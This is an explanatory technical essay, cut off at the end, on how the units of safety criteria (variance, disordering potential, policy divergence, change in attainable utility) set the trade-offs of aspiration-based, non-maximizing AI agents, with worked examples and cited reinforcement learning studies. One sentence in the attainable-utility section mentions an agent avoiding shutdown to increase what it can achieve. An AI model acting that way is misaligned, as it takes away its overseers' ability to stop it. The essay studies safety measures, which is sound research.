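# Putting an AI agent's safety criteria on a common scale

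## The safety criteria and the units they come in

In AI safety research, a safety criterion is a number that rates how unsafe or undesirable an action looks in one respect. Lower is better. One criterion may measure how widely the results of a task could vary, another how unpredictable the agent could make the world, and another how much an action would change what the agent can still achieve. An agent that uses several criteria has to combine them before it can choose an action, but the numbers come in different units, such as squared apples (for the variance in a number of apples), nats (a unit of entropy) and points of reward. Adding them is meaningless until somebody puts them on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects which action the agent takes.

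The problem matters most for agents that do not maximize anything. A standard reinforcement learning agent looks for the behavior with the highest expected reward, which usually leaves it with one best course of action or a few equivalent ones. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that receive a target range instead. Its example is a climate-managing system that must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Many courses of action could meet such a target, and safety criteria help the agent choose among them.

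### Tasks without a maximum

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each state, sometimes using memory. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, slightly corrected in February 2025) considers processes that have finitely many states and never return to a state once they have left it.

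Such a model normally includes a reward function. Dima and colleagues replace it with one or more evaluation metrics. These are quantities the task is about, such as apples collected or euros spent, and more is not assumed to be better. Each transition changes a metric by an amount they call the Delta, and the sum of the Deltas over an episode is the Total. The aspiration is the value the expected Total must equal, or the set of values it must fall within. With several metrics, the aspiration can be a region, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mixture of apples and oranges for at most one euro apiece.

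A shopping example from the project's post *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* shows how much freedom this leaves. A household robot can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay at home. Walking always gets it there, while public transport gets it there with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home empty-handed. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected Total is therefore between 3 and 6 apples for walking, between 2 and 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying at home. Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples in expectation (a fraction makes sense if the errand is weekly and deviations average out).

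A policy here consists of three probabilities: those of walking, taking public transport, and buying two packs on reaching the market. The aspiration imposes one equation on them, so a two-dimensional family of policies fulfills it. If any expected Total between 2 and 3 apples is acceptable, the family is three-dimensional. The only policy that maximizes apples is to walk and buy two packs.

Some policies in the family are alarming. For example, the robot could toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize for the rest of the episode, and the expectation would still be correct. The same post describes an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate, with global mean temperature as its metric. Using this method, the agent might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Fulfilling an aspiration is therefore no evidence that a policy is safe,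 and other criteria are needed to separate good policies from bad ones.

### Where the criteria enter

Before an episode starts, Dima and colleagues' agent computes one more reference policy than there are metrics. With a single metric, these are the policy that minimizes the expected Total and the one that maximizes it. Their expected Totals bound a range of results that the agent knows it can reach.

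1. For each reference policy, it lists the actions whose reachable results lie between the present aspiration and that policy's result. These lists contain the actions that pull the expected Total in a given direction.
2. It draws one candidate from the full set of actions and one from each list.
3. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits what the agent can still achieve after that action.
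4. It computes probabilities for the candidates that keep the mixture inside the aspiration, and makes the candidate from the full set as likely as possible.
5. It draws one candidate with those probabilities, carries it out, and adjusts the aspiration to the state that follows.

Only step 2 uses the safety criteria. It can use any selection procedure, because steps 3 and 4 restore the expected Total whatever the candidates are. The criteria therefore trade off against one another but not against the task, unlike in designs that subtract a safety penalty from a reward.

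For the draw itself, Dima and colleagues propose a softmin rule:

π(a) ∝ exp(−β Σ_j α_j g_j(a))

Here g_j(a) is the score of action a on criterion j, α_j is the criterion's weight, and β sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. At β = 0, every action on the list is equally likely. At β = 1, an action whose weighted sum is lower than another's by 1 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and as β grows the rule approaches strict minimization. An exponent must be a pure number, so each α_j must have the inverse of its criterion's unit.

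They advise against strict minimization, because unintended consequences of optimization are among the dangers the criteria should guard against. They base their approach on the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of some ordinary distribution of actions. They argue that a random choice among adequate actions is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That seems right when harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, but when they are common, randomness offers little protection and safety depends on the scores.

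### Variance of the Total

Variance measures how widely the Total scatters around its expectation. Dima and colleagues file it under performance and not under safety, but it enters the choice of action in the same way. They compute it from the expected square of the Total, M, which obeys a recursion over time:

M(s,a) = E[ ‖f‖² + 2 f·V(s′) + M(s′) ]

Var(s,a) = M(s,a) − ‖Q(s,a)‖²

In these formulas, f is the Delta of the next transition, s′ is the state that follows, V(s′) is the expected Total from there on, and Q(s,a) is the expected Total after action a. The recursion comes from squaring the sum of the next Delta and everything after it. It depends on how the agent will behave later, so the agent must work out its future policy first.

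Three ways of fulfilling the aspiration of 2.5 apples illustrate the criterion. The last column gives the Gini deviation, which is half the expected absolute difference between two independent draws of the Total.

| Plan | Possible Totals | Variance (apples²) | Gini deviation (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, otherwise stay home | 0 or 3 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Take public transport; at the market, buy two packs with probability 1/4, otherwise one | 0, 3 or 6 | 4.25 | 1.08 |
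| Maximize with probability 5/12, otherwise minimize | 0 or 6 | 8.75 | 1.46 |

The unit of variance is the square of the metric's unit. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, point out that if a reinforcement learning designer multiplies all rewards by c, the expected return grows by a factor of c and the variance by c². If the apples are counted in packs of three, every variance in the table shrinks to a ninth and the expected Total to a third. Luo and colleagues propose the Gini deviation partly because it grows by a factor of c, as the expected return does. Both measures rank the three plans alike, but the coin-toss plan's variance is seven times the walking plan's, while its Gini deviation is only three and a half times as large. A weighted sum depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, and those distances depend on which measure of scatter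 the designer picked.

With more than one evaluation metric, a single criterion can mix units. The double bars in the formulas stand for the length of a vector, so the variance of a Total in apples and euros is the variance of the apples plus the variance of the euros, which adds squared apples to squared euros. Suppose one action has variances of 4 squared apples and 1 squared euro, and another has 1 squared apple and 2 squared euros. The sums are 5 and 3, so the second action looks better. If the money is measured in cents instead, the euro variances become 10,000 and 20,000, the sums become 10,004 and 20,001, and the first action looks better, although neither action has changed.

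Dima and colleagues report that all parts of their method stay the same under affine changes of the metrics, with two exceptions. An affine change multiplies the metrics by fixed numbers, possibly combining them, and adds constants. For example, it can turn euros into cents, or counts of apples and oranges into counts of fruit and apples. Such changes preserve what the method relies on, which is whether one set lies inside another and in what proportions points mix. One exception is the search for reference policies, which compares angles between directions in the space of metrics. Converting euros to cents stretches one axis and so alters those angles, though rotations and reflections do not. The agent may then settle on other reference policies and behave differently, while still meeting its aspiration. The other exception is "certain safety criteria such as total variance". They also suggest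 a simpler substitute for variance, which is to choose actions whose aspirations lie close to the present one. With several metrics, this should have the same weakness, because it too measures distance by combining different units, such as apples and euros.

### Disordering potential

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. The entropy of k equally likely outcomes is the logarithm of k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The disordering potential of a state is the largest entropy the agent could give the future, starting from that state. Dima and colleagues introduce it as a form of fail-safety. An agent that avoids states with a high disordering potential has less power to disorder its surroundings, whether through an internal failure or on purpose.

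They define it as the entropy of the sequence of future states under the policy that makes this entropy largest. To compute it they work backward from the terminal states, where it is zero:

H(s,a) = E[ −log P(s′|s,a) + H(s′) ]

H(s) = log Σ_a exp H(s,a)

The first line adds the surprise of the next transition to the potential of the state it leads to. The second line is the maximum of Σ_a p_a (H(s,a) − log p_a) over the action probabilities p_a. The maximum occurs when each p_a is proportional to exp H(s,a), and substituting these probabilities gives log Σ_a exp H(s,a).

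In the shopping problem, the recursion gives a larger entropy than the stated definition allows. At the market, both purchases lead straight to the end of the day, so the recursion gives H = log(1 + 1) = 0.69 nats. From home, walking has a score of log 2, public transport log 3 and staying put 0, so H = log(2 + 3 + 1) = log 6, or 1.79 nats. But the model has only three states (home, market, end of day) and so only two possible sequences of states, one through the market and one not. The entropy of two sequences cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats.

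The extra 1.10 nats come from the agent's own choices. The term −log p_a counts randomness in the actions whether or not it shows in the states, and the shopping problem has six distinct action-state sequences. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) derives the same kind of log-sum-exp formula, with discounting and adjustable weights, for the joint entropy of actions and states. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) treats the entropy of the states alone, in bits. It first averages over the actions to get the probability of moving from one state to the next, then takes the entropy. Finding the maximum then requires a convex optimization program.

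The two quantities are equal when each transition reveals the agent's action. Otherwise the recursion gives the larger number. For example, ten buttons with identical effects would add log 10 = 2.3 nats to the recursion's result without making the world any less predictable. A designer can make the two quantities equal by having every state record the previous action, but then randomness in the agent's actions counts as disorder. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) makes a similar criticism of empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its future, calling it "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding".

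Entropy also depends on how finely the world model divides states. Suppose a modeler splits every outcome into two equally likely variants that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether a coin on the pavement shows heads or tails. Each transition then adds log 2 = 0.69 nats. If all courses of action take the same number of transitions, every score rises by the same amount and the softmin rule gives the same probabilities as before. But in the shopping problem, staying at home takes one transition and walking to the market and back takes two, so the gap between their scores widens from 0.69 to 1.39 nats. Describing the market in detail and the home coarsely can widen it much further. One possible remedy, mentioned in the post with the shopping example, is to give the agent an estimate of the entropy hidden inside each transition. But someone would still have to decide what the estimate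 should include, since the physical world has no obvious finest level of description.

Two later papers from the same line of work leave this difficulty unresolved. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure in bits how many goals a person can reach, so being able to choose among k goals with certainty counts as log₂ k bits. They reject treating each single end state as a goal, partly because the resulting set of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". Their formula squares each probability of success before adding, to reward reliability. If each end state were a goal, splitting every one into two equally likely variants would turn k certain goals into 2k goals with a probability of one half each. The person's measured power would fall by one bit, although nothing in their life had changed. Heitzig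 and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, considered adding axioms about model refinement to pin down how they measure goal attainment, but left them out because they would have needed complicated extra notation.

Another criterion from Dima and colleagues, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also in nats. It measures how far the agent's policy departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. An action's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for that action to the default policy's, plus the expected divergence of later steps. The agent's own probability is not yet available when it rates the action, so it uses a guess, such as 1/3 when there is one metric. With that guess, an action that the default policy takes 1% of the time scores log 33.3 ≈ 3.5 nats for that step. Adding identical buttons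 does not by itself change a state's score on this criterion, because the default policy's probabilities always sum to one.

### Change in attainable utility

Attainable utility is the most expected reward an agent could still collect from a state for a given reward function. Turner and colleagues use it to measure disruption. They supply the agent with auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on, which it does not pursue, and compare what it could achieve on each after an action with what it could achieve after the no-op ∅, the action of doing nothing:

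Σ_i | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅) |

Q_i(s,a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for R_i. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, its attainable utility falls for everything the machine could have made, so the sum of the changes is large. Gains count as much as losses because an agent that avoids being shut down increases what it could achieve, and the measure should include that increase.

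The unit is that of the auxiliary rewards, and it is arbitrary. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policy unchanged but makes its term in the sum ten times as large. Turner and colleagues note this and divide by a second quantity to remove the arbitrariness. The sum has the same problem as variance with several metrics, because each auxiliary function could have its own scale. In their experiments, they drew the functions at random with values between 0 and 1, which gives them all the same range by convention.

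Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward is usually harmless because it raises both terms of the difference equally. But if an action ends the episode, the constant keeps accumulating only in the inaction term, and the measured disruption grows with it.

### What a unit does and does not fix

Two quantities are commensurable if they can be measured in a common unit. Apples and euros, for example, are not commensurable unless apples are given a price. Disordering potential and divergence from a default policy are both measured in nats, so their sizes can be compared, but a nat of divergence is not necessarily as bad as a nat of disordering potential.

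Scales also differ in how much about them is arbitrary. For length, only the unit is arbitrary. Switching from meters to feet changes the numbers, but not what counts as zero length or whether one plank is twice as long as another. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit also has an arbitrary zero, so "twice as warm" means nothing, though one rise in temperature can still be twice another. The criteria in this section mostly resemble length.

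| Criterion | Unit | A score of zero means | What changes the score although the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the Total | squared unit of the metric | the Total is certain | the metric's unit; with several metrics, their relative units |
| Disordering potential | nats | the agent cannot make the future unpredictable | how finely the model divides states; under the recursion, redundant actions |
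| Divergence from a default policy | nats | the policy matches the default throughout | the choice of default policy; the guess at the agent's own probability |
| Change in attainable utility | unit of the auxiliary reward | the action preserves attainable utility as well as doing nothing would | the size of the auxiliary rewards |

A criterion that used the level of attainable utility, rather than its change, would have neither a natural unit nor a natural zero, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This is because a designer is free to rescale a reward function or add a constant to it. Probabilities avoid both problems. Heitzig and Potham measure a person's ability to reach a goal as a discounted probability, and count it as an advantage that this number has a natural range from 0 to 1, whereas utility functions are not unique.

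## How the choice of units fixes the trade-off

A weighted sum of criteria, L(a) = Σ_j α_j g_j(a), puts a price on each criterion in terms of every other. Suppose an action's score on criterion i falls by one unit. The sum falls by α_i, and it returns to its old value if the score on criterion j rises by x units, where α_j x = α_i. Therefore

x = α_i / α_j

If criteria i and j have weights α_i and α_j, the agent will accept up to α_i/α_j more units of j to have one unit less of i. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two criteria. For example, if the weight on disordering potential is 3 per nat and the weight on variance is 0.5 per squared euro, the agent will accept up to 6 more squared euros of variance to reduce disordering potential by one nat.

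Each weight has the inverse of its criterion's unit, so the 3 is 3 per nat and the 0.5 is 0.5 per squared euro. Dividing the first by the second gives 6 squared euros per nat.

The rate is also the same at every level of the scores, so the agent would give up the same number of nats to avoid one more squared euro of variance however widely an action's results already scatter. If their standard deviation is 2 euros, the extra variance raises it to 2.24 euros. If it is 100 euros, the extra variance raises it by only half a cent. A designer who thinks about scatter in euros therefore cannot use a weight on variance to set a constant number of nats per euro of standard deviation.

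Under the softmin rule of Dima and colleagues, weights also have a meaning in terms of probability. The odds of action a against action b are

π(a)/π(b) = exp(−β Σ_j α_j (g_j(a) − g_j(b)))

Raising criterion j by one unit for action a multiplies the odds of choosing a over any other action by exp(−βα_j). If βα_j is 0.69, each extra unit halves the odds, and ten extra units divide them by about a thousand. Only the products βα_j matter, so doubling β and halving all the weights does not change the agent's behavior. The ratios of the weights determine the trade-off between criteria, and their overall size, together with β, determines how random the agent is. Changing the unit of a single criterion without adjusting its weight changes both the trade-off and the randomness.

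### One choice in three sets of units

In an invented example, an agent whose task involves money can take action A, B or C, all of which are compatible with its aspiration.

| Action | Disordering potential (nats) | Variance of the Total (squared euros) | Change in attainable utility (points of auxiliary reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.0 | 9 | 0.20 |
| C | 3.0 | 6 | 0.05 |

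The designer sets all weights to 1 and adds up the criteria. A has the lowest sum, 6.3. Then a colleague counts money in hundreds of euros, which divides every variance by 10,000, and B now has the lowest sum. Another colleague multiplies the auxiliary reward function by 100, which leaves its best policy unchanged, and C now has the lowest sum. The last column gives the probability that the softmin rule picks the option with the lowest sum at β = 1.

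| Units | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Lowest | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euros, original auxiliary reward | 6.30 | 10.20 | 9.05 | A | 92% |
| Hundreds of euros, original auxiliary reward | 2.3004 | 1.2009 | 3.0506 | B | 67% |
| Hundreds of euros, auxiliary reward times 100 | 32.0004 | 21.0009 | 8.0006 | C | over 99.999% |

The actions have the same consequences with the same probabilities in every row, and they rank in the same order on each criterion taken alone.

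A much smaller change of units is enough to put B ahead of A. B is lower than A by one nat and 0.1 points, but its variance is 5 squared euros higher, so A wins only if the weight on variance is above 1.1/5 = 0.22 per squared euro. Measuring money in units of five euros gives a weight of 1/25 = 0.04, so B wins. Measuring it in cents keeps A ahead and increases its lead over C from 2.75 to about 20,000, so in practice the agent always chooses A. The softmin rule then amounts to the strict minimization that Dima and colleagues advise against, even though β is unchanged.

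The choice of units can change which action wins here because each of the three actions is the best on one criterion. If a fourth action were worse than A on every criterion, it would lose to A in any units, as long as all weights are positive. Moving a criterion's zero point doesn't change the ranking, because adding 5 to the variance of every action, for example, adds the same amount to every sum.

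### Why equal weights are a judgment

Setting all weights to 1 still commits the designer to a trade-off, even though it can look neutral. With these weights, the agent will accept one more squared euro of variance to save a nat in the first row of the table, and 10,000 more in the second. These rates cannot both be neutral, and a designer with no opinion about the right rate has no reason to prefer either.

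The units come from conventions that have nothing to do with safety. People count in euros because of where they live, and they use nats because natural logarithms simplify the formulas. Reporting entropy in bits instead of nats would multiply every entropy score by 1.44 and so, with equal weights, make entropy count for 44% more. Anyone who chooses equal weights is therefore making a claim about how bad things are relative to each other, and may not realize it.

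### Can the weights absorb the units?

One objection is that rescaling is harmless if the weights change too. When the colleague divides the variances by 10,000, the designer can multiply the weight on variance by 10,000. Every product α_j g_j is then unchanged, and A wins again. On this view, the example shows a bookkeeping error rather than a deeper problem with units.

The objection is correct as mathematics, and it has a consequence for every scaling method. Let n_j be a normalizer, the quantity by which a designer divides criterion j to remove its unit. Then

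α_j g_j = (α_j n_j) · (g_j / n_j)

The normalized score g_j/n_j is a pure number, and so is its new weight w_j = α_j n_j. Whatever the normalizers are, the designer can reproduce any earlier trade-off by choosing the weights w_j. Dividing by a fixed normalizer therefore adds no information about values, so it doesn't help the designer decide how bad a nat is.

Normalizing the criteria can make the meaning of a weight easier to see. Suppose the designer normalizes by 1 nat, by 25 squared euros (a standard deviation of 5 euros) and by 0.1 points of auxiliary reward. Equal weights then treat these three amounts as equally bad. The sums are 5.16 for A, 3.36 for B and 3.74 for C, so B wins. Someone who knows the task can see what the weights imply and may well disagree that a standard deviation of 5 euros is as bad as 1 nat. They would be less likely to question the equivalent weight of 0.04 per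 squared euro.

The objection also depends on somebody noticing the change of unit and correcting for it. That is easy in a table with three rows, but harder when a designer copies weights from another project or when the reward function comes from other people. And if the normalizer varies, for example from state to state, a constant w_j no longer corresponds to a constant α_j, so the exchange rate varies too.

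Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, tested what happens when the scale of a reward changes but the weights don't. Their simplest test resembles the example above: an agent chooses among three actions (up, right and left) and receives two kinds of reward, both to be maximized. The agent learned to go up with equal weights of 0.5 and 0.5, right with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which favor the first reward, and left with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which favor the second. They then multiplied the first reward by 20 and kept the weights. The agent now preferred right in all three cases, even when the weights were meant to favor the second reward, because weights of 0.1 and 0.9 now acted like weights of 2 and 0.9 on the original rewards.

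Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the same effect in a harder task, in which a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom has to run fast while using little energy. After they multiplied the energy penalty by ten, policies trained on weighted sums no longer reached a high task reward. Dividing the penalty's weight by ten would have exactly undone the change, but a designer would have to know about the factor to do this. The researchers make the general point that knowing which objective matters more does not narrow down the reasonable weights unless the designer also knows the scale of each reward.

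The paper's own method uses no weights. For each objective, it computes a separate improved distribution over actions and limits how far it may move from the current policy, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. An objective with a higher limit has more influence on the next policy. Multiplying a reward by 20 has no effect, because the method divides each objective's values by a temperature computed from the limit, and that temperature also becomes 20 times larger. In the three-action test the agent kept its original choices, and in the running task the method still found policies with a high task reward.

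Setting each objective's limit in nats removes the dependence on reward units, but the designer still has to judge what the limits should be. If two objectives have the same limit of 0.01 nats, each can pull the policy equally far at each update. A designer may find it easier to decide how much influence each objective should have than to compare their rewards. But equal influence is not necessarily right, because a trivial objective then gets as much pull as a serious one until somebody lowers its limit.

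### A measured case: reward against randomness

The best-documented example of an exchange rate that depends on units comes from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in robotics. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, gave it an objective with two terms:

J(π) = Σ_t E[ r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]

Here r is the reward and H is the entropy, in nats, of the agent's own choice of action. Entropy is desirable in this setting because an agent that acts randomly explores more, whereas disordering potential counts against an action. The coefficient α, called the temperature, is an explicit exchange rate that sets how many points of reward the agent will give up for one more nat of entropy.

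They also state the objection from the previous section, leaving α out of most of their formulas because it "can always be subsumed into the reward by scaling it". The algorithm moves the policy toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, so multiplying all rewards by 5 has the same effect as dividing α by 5. Suppose two actions in a single-step problem have rewards that differ by one point. At α = 1, the better action is 2.7 times as likely as the other. Multiplying the rewards by 5 makes it 148 times as likely, and dividing them by 5 makes it only 1.2 times as likely.

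Haarnoja and colleagues tested this on Ant-v1, a simulated walking robot, by training it with the same rewards at different scales. When the rewards were small, the policy became nearly uniform, so the robot moved almost at random and performed much worse. When the rewards were large, the robot learned quickly at first, but the policy then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions because it had stopped exploring. With rewards in between, the robot learned faster and performed better in the end. Reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task. They used a factor of 5 for four of their six tasks, 20 for one version of a humanoid robot and 10 for another.

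In principle, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does not have this problem, because the policy that maximizes a sum of rewards also maximizes five times that sum. The unit of reward starts to matter when the objective includes a second quantity.

In a follow-up from the same year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, stopped setting α by hand. Picking it is hard, they argue, partly because the size of the rewards changes during training as the agent improves. They instead ask for the highest expected reward among policies whose average entropy is at least some target H̄. The temperature becomes the multiplier that enforces this constraint, and the algorithm adjusts it by taking small steps to reduce

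J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − α H̄ ]

α rises when the policy's entropy is below the target, which increases the reward for randomness, and falls when entropy is above the target. Multiplying all rewards by 5 no longer changes the ideal policy, because α settles at a value five times as high. The automatic version worked well on every benchmark task tested, without separate tuning.

The designer now chooses an amount of entropy, and the exchange rate follows from it. The algorithm's default target is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a simulated robot with six. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. A uniform choice from an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. The algorithm keeps each action between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. A target of −1 per dimension is thus the entropy of a uniform choice from an interval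 of width 0.37, a bit less than a fifth of that range.

This target implicitly depends on the unit of action. If an engineer describes the same motor commands on a scale from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the same behavior has 2.3 more nats of entropy in each dimension. A target of −1 then allows only a tenth as much randomness relative to the range. Automatic tuning therefore replaces a dependence on the unit of reward with a dependence on the unit of action, which is easier to standardize.

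### How recent work sets the coefficient

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes automatic tuning as the usual practice now and gives the same default target. It adds that safety-critical control may need a more conservative target or a separate safety layer. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep automatic tuning but replace the default target.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, wanted one setting for robots with very different numbers of joints. They specify how noisy each action should be, as a standard deviation of 0.15, and convert it into an entropy target with the formula for a Gaussian distribution, ½ log(2πe · 0.15²) ≈ −0.48 nats for each dimension. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastDSAC*, set the target to 0 for all tasks, arguing that the default makes the randomness shrink too early. Their agent learns which joints can tolerate noise and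 shifts it there. Converting all three targets into standard deviations makes them easier to compare:

| Target used by | Nats for each action dimension | Standard deviation of a Gaussian with that entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | −1 | 0.09 |
| Kim and colleagues | −0.48 | 0.15 |
| Xue and colleagues | 0 (on average) | 0.24 |

A joint command that varies by 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 is easier to picture than an entropy of −0.48 nats. Kim and colleagues' conversion shows people what they are choosing, though it adds no information about what is desirable.

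Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, object to requiring the same entropy at every step. They instead give the agent an entropy budget for the whole trajectory, so it can act more randomly where randomness does least damage. The budget is the default target multiplied by a factor ρ and divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. They set ρ to 1 for most tasks but to 20 for two walking robots that fall over easily when they act too randomly. Since the default target is negative, a larger ρ means less randomness. Their agent got higher returns than the algorithm it builds on (12,542 against 10,829 on the humanoid, for example), but they still had to decide which robots needed the larger ρ.

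When the list of actions is finite, the entropy target is usually a fraction of the largest possible entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of actions. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) reports that a fraction of 0.5 works in standard environments but fails in a shooting task with 300 action choices. Half of log 300 is 2.85 nats, the entropy of choosing evenly among 17 actions. As the agent shoots its targets, fewer good actions remain, so it cannot maintain that much entropy and also play well. The automatic tuning raises α until the entropy term overpowers the reward, so even a target without units can imply an absurd exchange rate between the two. The task needed a fraction of 0.1 or 0.2, which corresponds to about two or three equally likely actions.

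Setting a minimum for the temperature α can also make the trade-off depend on the units of reward, even when α is tuned automatically. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, tunes α automatically toward an entropy target of −1.8 but never lets α fall below 0.018. That minimum is an amount of reward per nat. If a later user divided all the rewards by 100, the same minimum would be a hundred times as high relative to them, and the agent could end up more random than the target requires.

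Soft actor-critic has only two terms, so setting a target for its randomness fixes the exchange rate between them. An agent with three safety criteria has two independent exchange rates, and controlling its randomness fixes neither. In the invented example, the designer could adjust β, rather than keep it fixed, so that the most likely action is always 50 times as likely as the least likely one. The agent would then be about equally random in all three sets of units, but it would still choose A with 92% probability in the first, B with 89% in the second and C with 88% in the third.

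## Scaling each criterion by its range

Range normalization removes a criterion's unit by comparing each score with the lowest and highest values the criterion can take, m_j and M_j:

ĝ_j(a) = (g_j(a) − m_j) / (M_j − m_j)

The result has no units and lies between 0 and 1. Counting money in cents, measuring entropy in bits or multiplying an auxiliary reward by 100 doesn't change it, because the conversion factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For the three invented actions of the previous section, the scores range from 1 to 3 nats, from 4 to 9 squared euros, and from 0.05 to 0.30 points of auxiliary reward.

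| Action | Disordering potential | Variance | Change in attainable utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

C now wins in all three sets of units, which previously gave three different winners. The margin is small, and at β = 1 the softmin rule picks C with only 37% probability.

The normalized sum still contains exchange rates. The scores span 2 nats, 5 squared euros and 0.25 points, so with equal weights, these three amounts count as equally bad, and the agent will accept 2.5 squared euros of variance to avoid one nat. That rate follows from which actions happened to be available, not from anyone's choice.

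Normalization also cancels only multiplication by a constant and addition of a constant, and a designer can re-express a criterion in other ways. For example, an entropy of H nats is the entropy of e^H equally likely outcomes. Counted in outcomes, the disordering potentials of A, B and C are 7.4, 2.7 and 20.1, which normalize to 0.27, 0 and 1. The sums become 1.27, 1.6 and 1.4, and A wins. Both versions rank the actions in the same order on entropy, but A is halfway between B and C when entropy is measured in nats and much closer to B when it is counted in outcomes.

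### Where the minimum and maximum come from

The formula leaves open which values count as possible. A designer has three options.

| Range | Minimum and maximum | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | the lowest and highest scores among the actions the agent can take now | adding or removing an action |
| Feasible results | the lowest and highest values the agent can reach from its current state | moving to another state, or gaining or losing an option anywhere ahead |
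| Fixed bounds | limits from theory or convention, such as 0 and 1 for a probability | a decision by the designer |

The range over available actions takes the least computation, since the agent needs only the scores it has already computed. Finding the range of feasible results requires planning. Dima and colleagues' agent already computes this range for the expected Total of a single metric, but not for the variance or the disordering potential. It would have to solve a separate problem for each of those.

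### How an added action reverses the choice

Suppose the agent discovers a fourth action, D, with a disordering potential of 3.0 nats, a variance of 9 squared euros and a change in attainable utility of 1.05 points. D is no better than C on any criterion and worse on two, so the agent has no reason to take it, but including D widens the range of one criterion.

| Action | Sum without D | Sum with D |
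|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| D | – | 3 |

With D added, A wins. The scores for attainable utility used to span 0.25 points and now span 1 point, so each point counts a quarter as much as before. This helps A, whose main fault was its effect on attainable utility. A would be slightly ahead of C even if D changed attainable utility by only 0.33 points.

Removing actions can disrupt the ranking just as much. When only two actions are left, scaling gives one of them 0 and the other 1 on every criterion where they differ, however small the difference. Each action's sum is then the number of criteria on which it loses. In the example, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each on two of the three criteria. An agent offered the actions in pairs would therefore have cyclic preferences, with no best action.

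Decision analysts call a scale local if it depends on the options at hand and global if it doesn't. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, criticizes local scales because they tend to exaggerate small differences. With only two actions, for example, a difference of 0.001 nats would count as much as one of 2 nats.

A defender of local scales could point out that the available actions carry information. If D exists, disruptions of a whole point are possible in this situation, and a designer who knew nothing about attainable utility might learn that 0.30 is modest. That is a reason to revise a guess about the scale once, but not to change the exchange rate whenever the list of actions changes. The list often depends on how an engineer encoded the actions or how long a search program ran, and D's presence doesn't change what A and C would do to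 the world.

Dima and colleagues' agent would have this problem within a single decision, because it draws candidate actions from several lists. If it normalized the criteria separately over each list, two actions that appeared on more than one list could rank in a different order on each.

All of these reversals come from dividing by the range. Subtracting the minimum does not affect the ranking in a single choice, because it shifts every action's sum by the same amount. It can affect the ranking when the number of items added up varies. Morton showed that this can cause a reversal in project portfolios, where analysts sometimes give the worst project a value of zero. An agent would have a similar problem if it added up normalized scores along plans of different lengths.

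### The apple example

Heitzig's SatisfIA project has worked through three simple criteria that include normalization. Let E(s) be the expected Total the agent currently aspires to, and E(s,a) the closest value to it that is still feasible after action a. V_min(s) and V_max(s) are the lowest and highest expected Totals feasible from state s, and Q_min(s,a) and Q_max(s,a) are the same limits after action a. The action's expected immediate Delta is δ(a).

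- **Squared deviation of aspiration:** SDA = (E(s,a) − E(s))² / (V_max(s) − V_min(s))²
- **Squared extremity of aspiration:** SEA = 4 · [(E(s,a) − Q_min(s,a)) / (Q_max(s,a) − Q_min(s,a)) − ½]²
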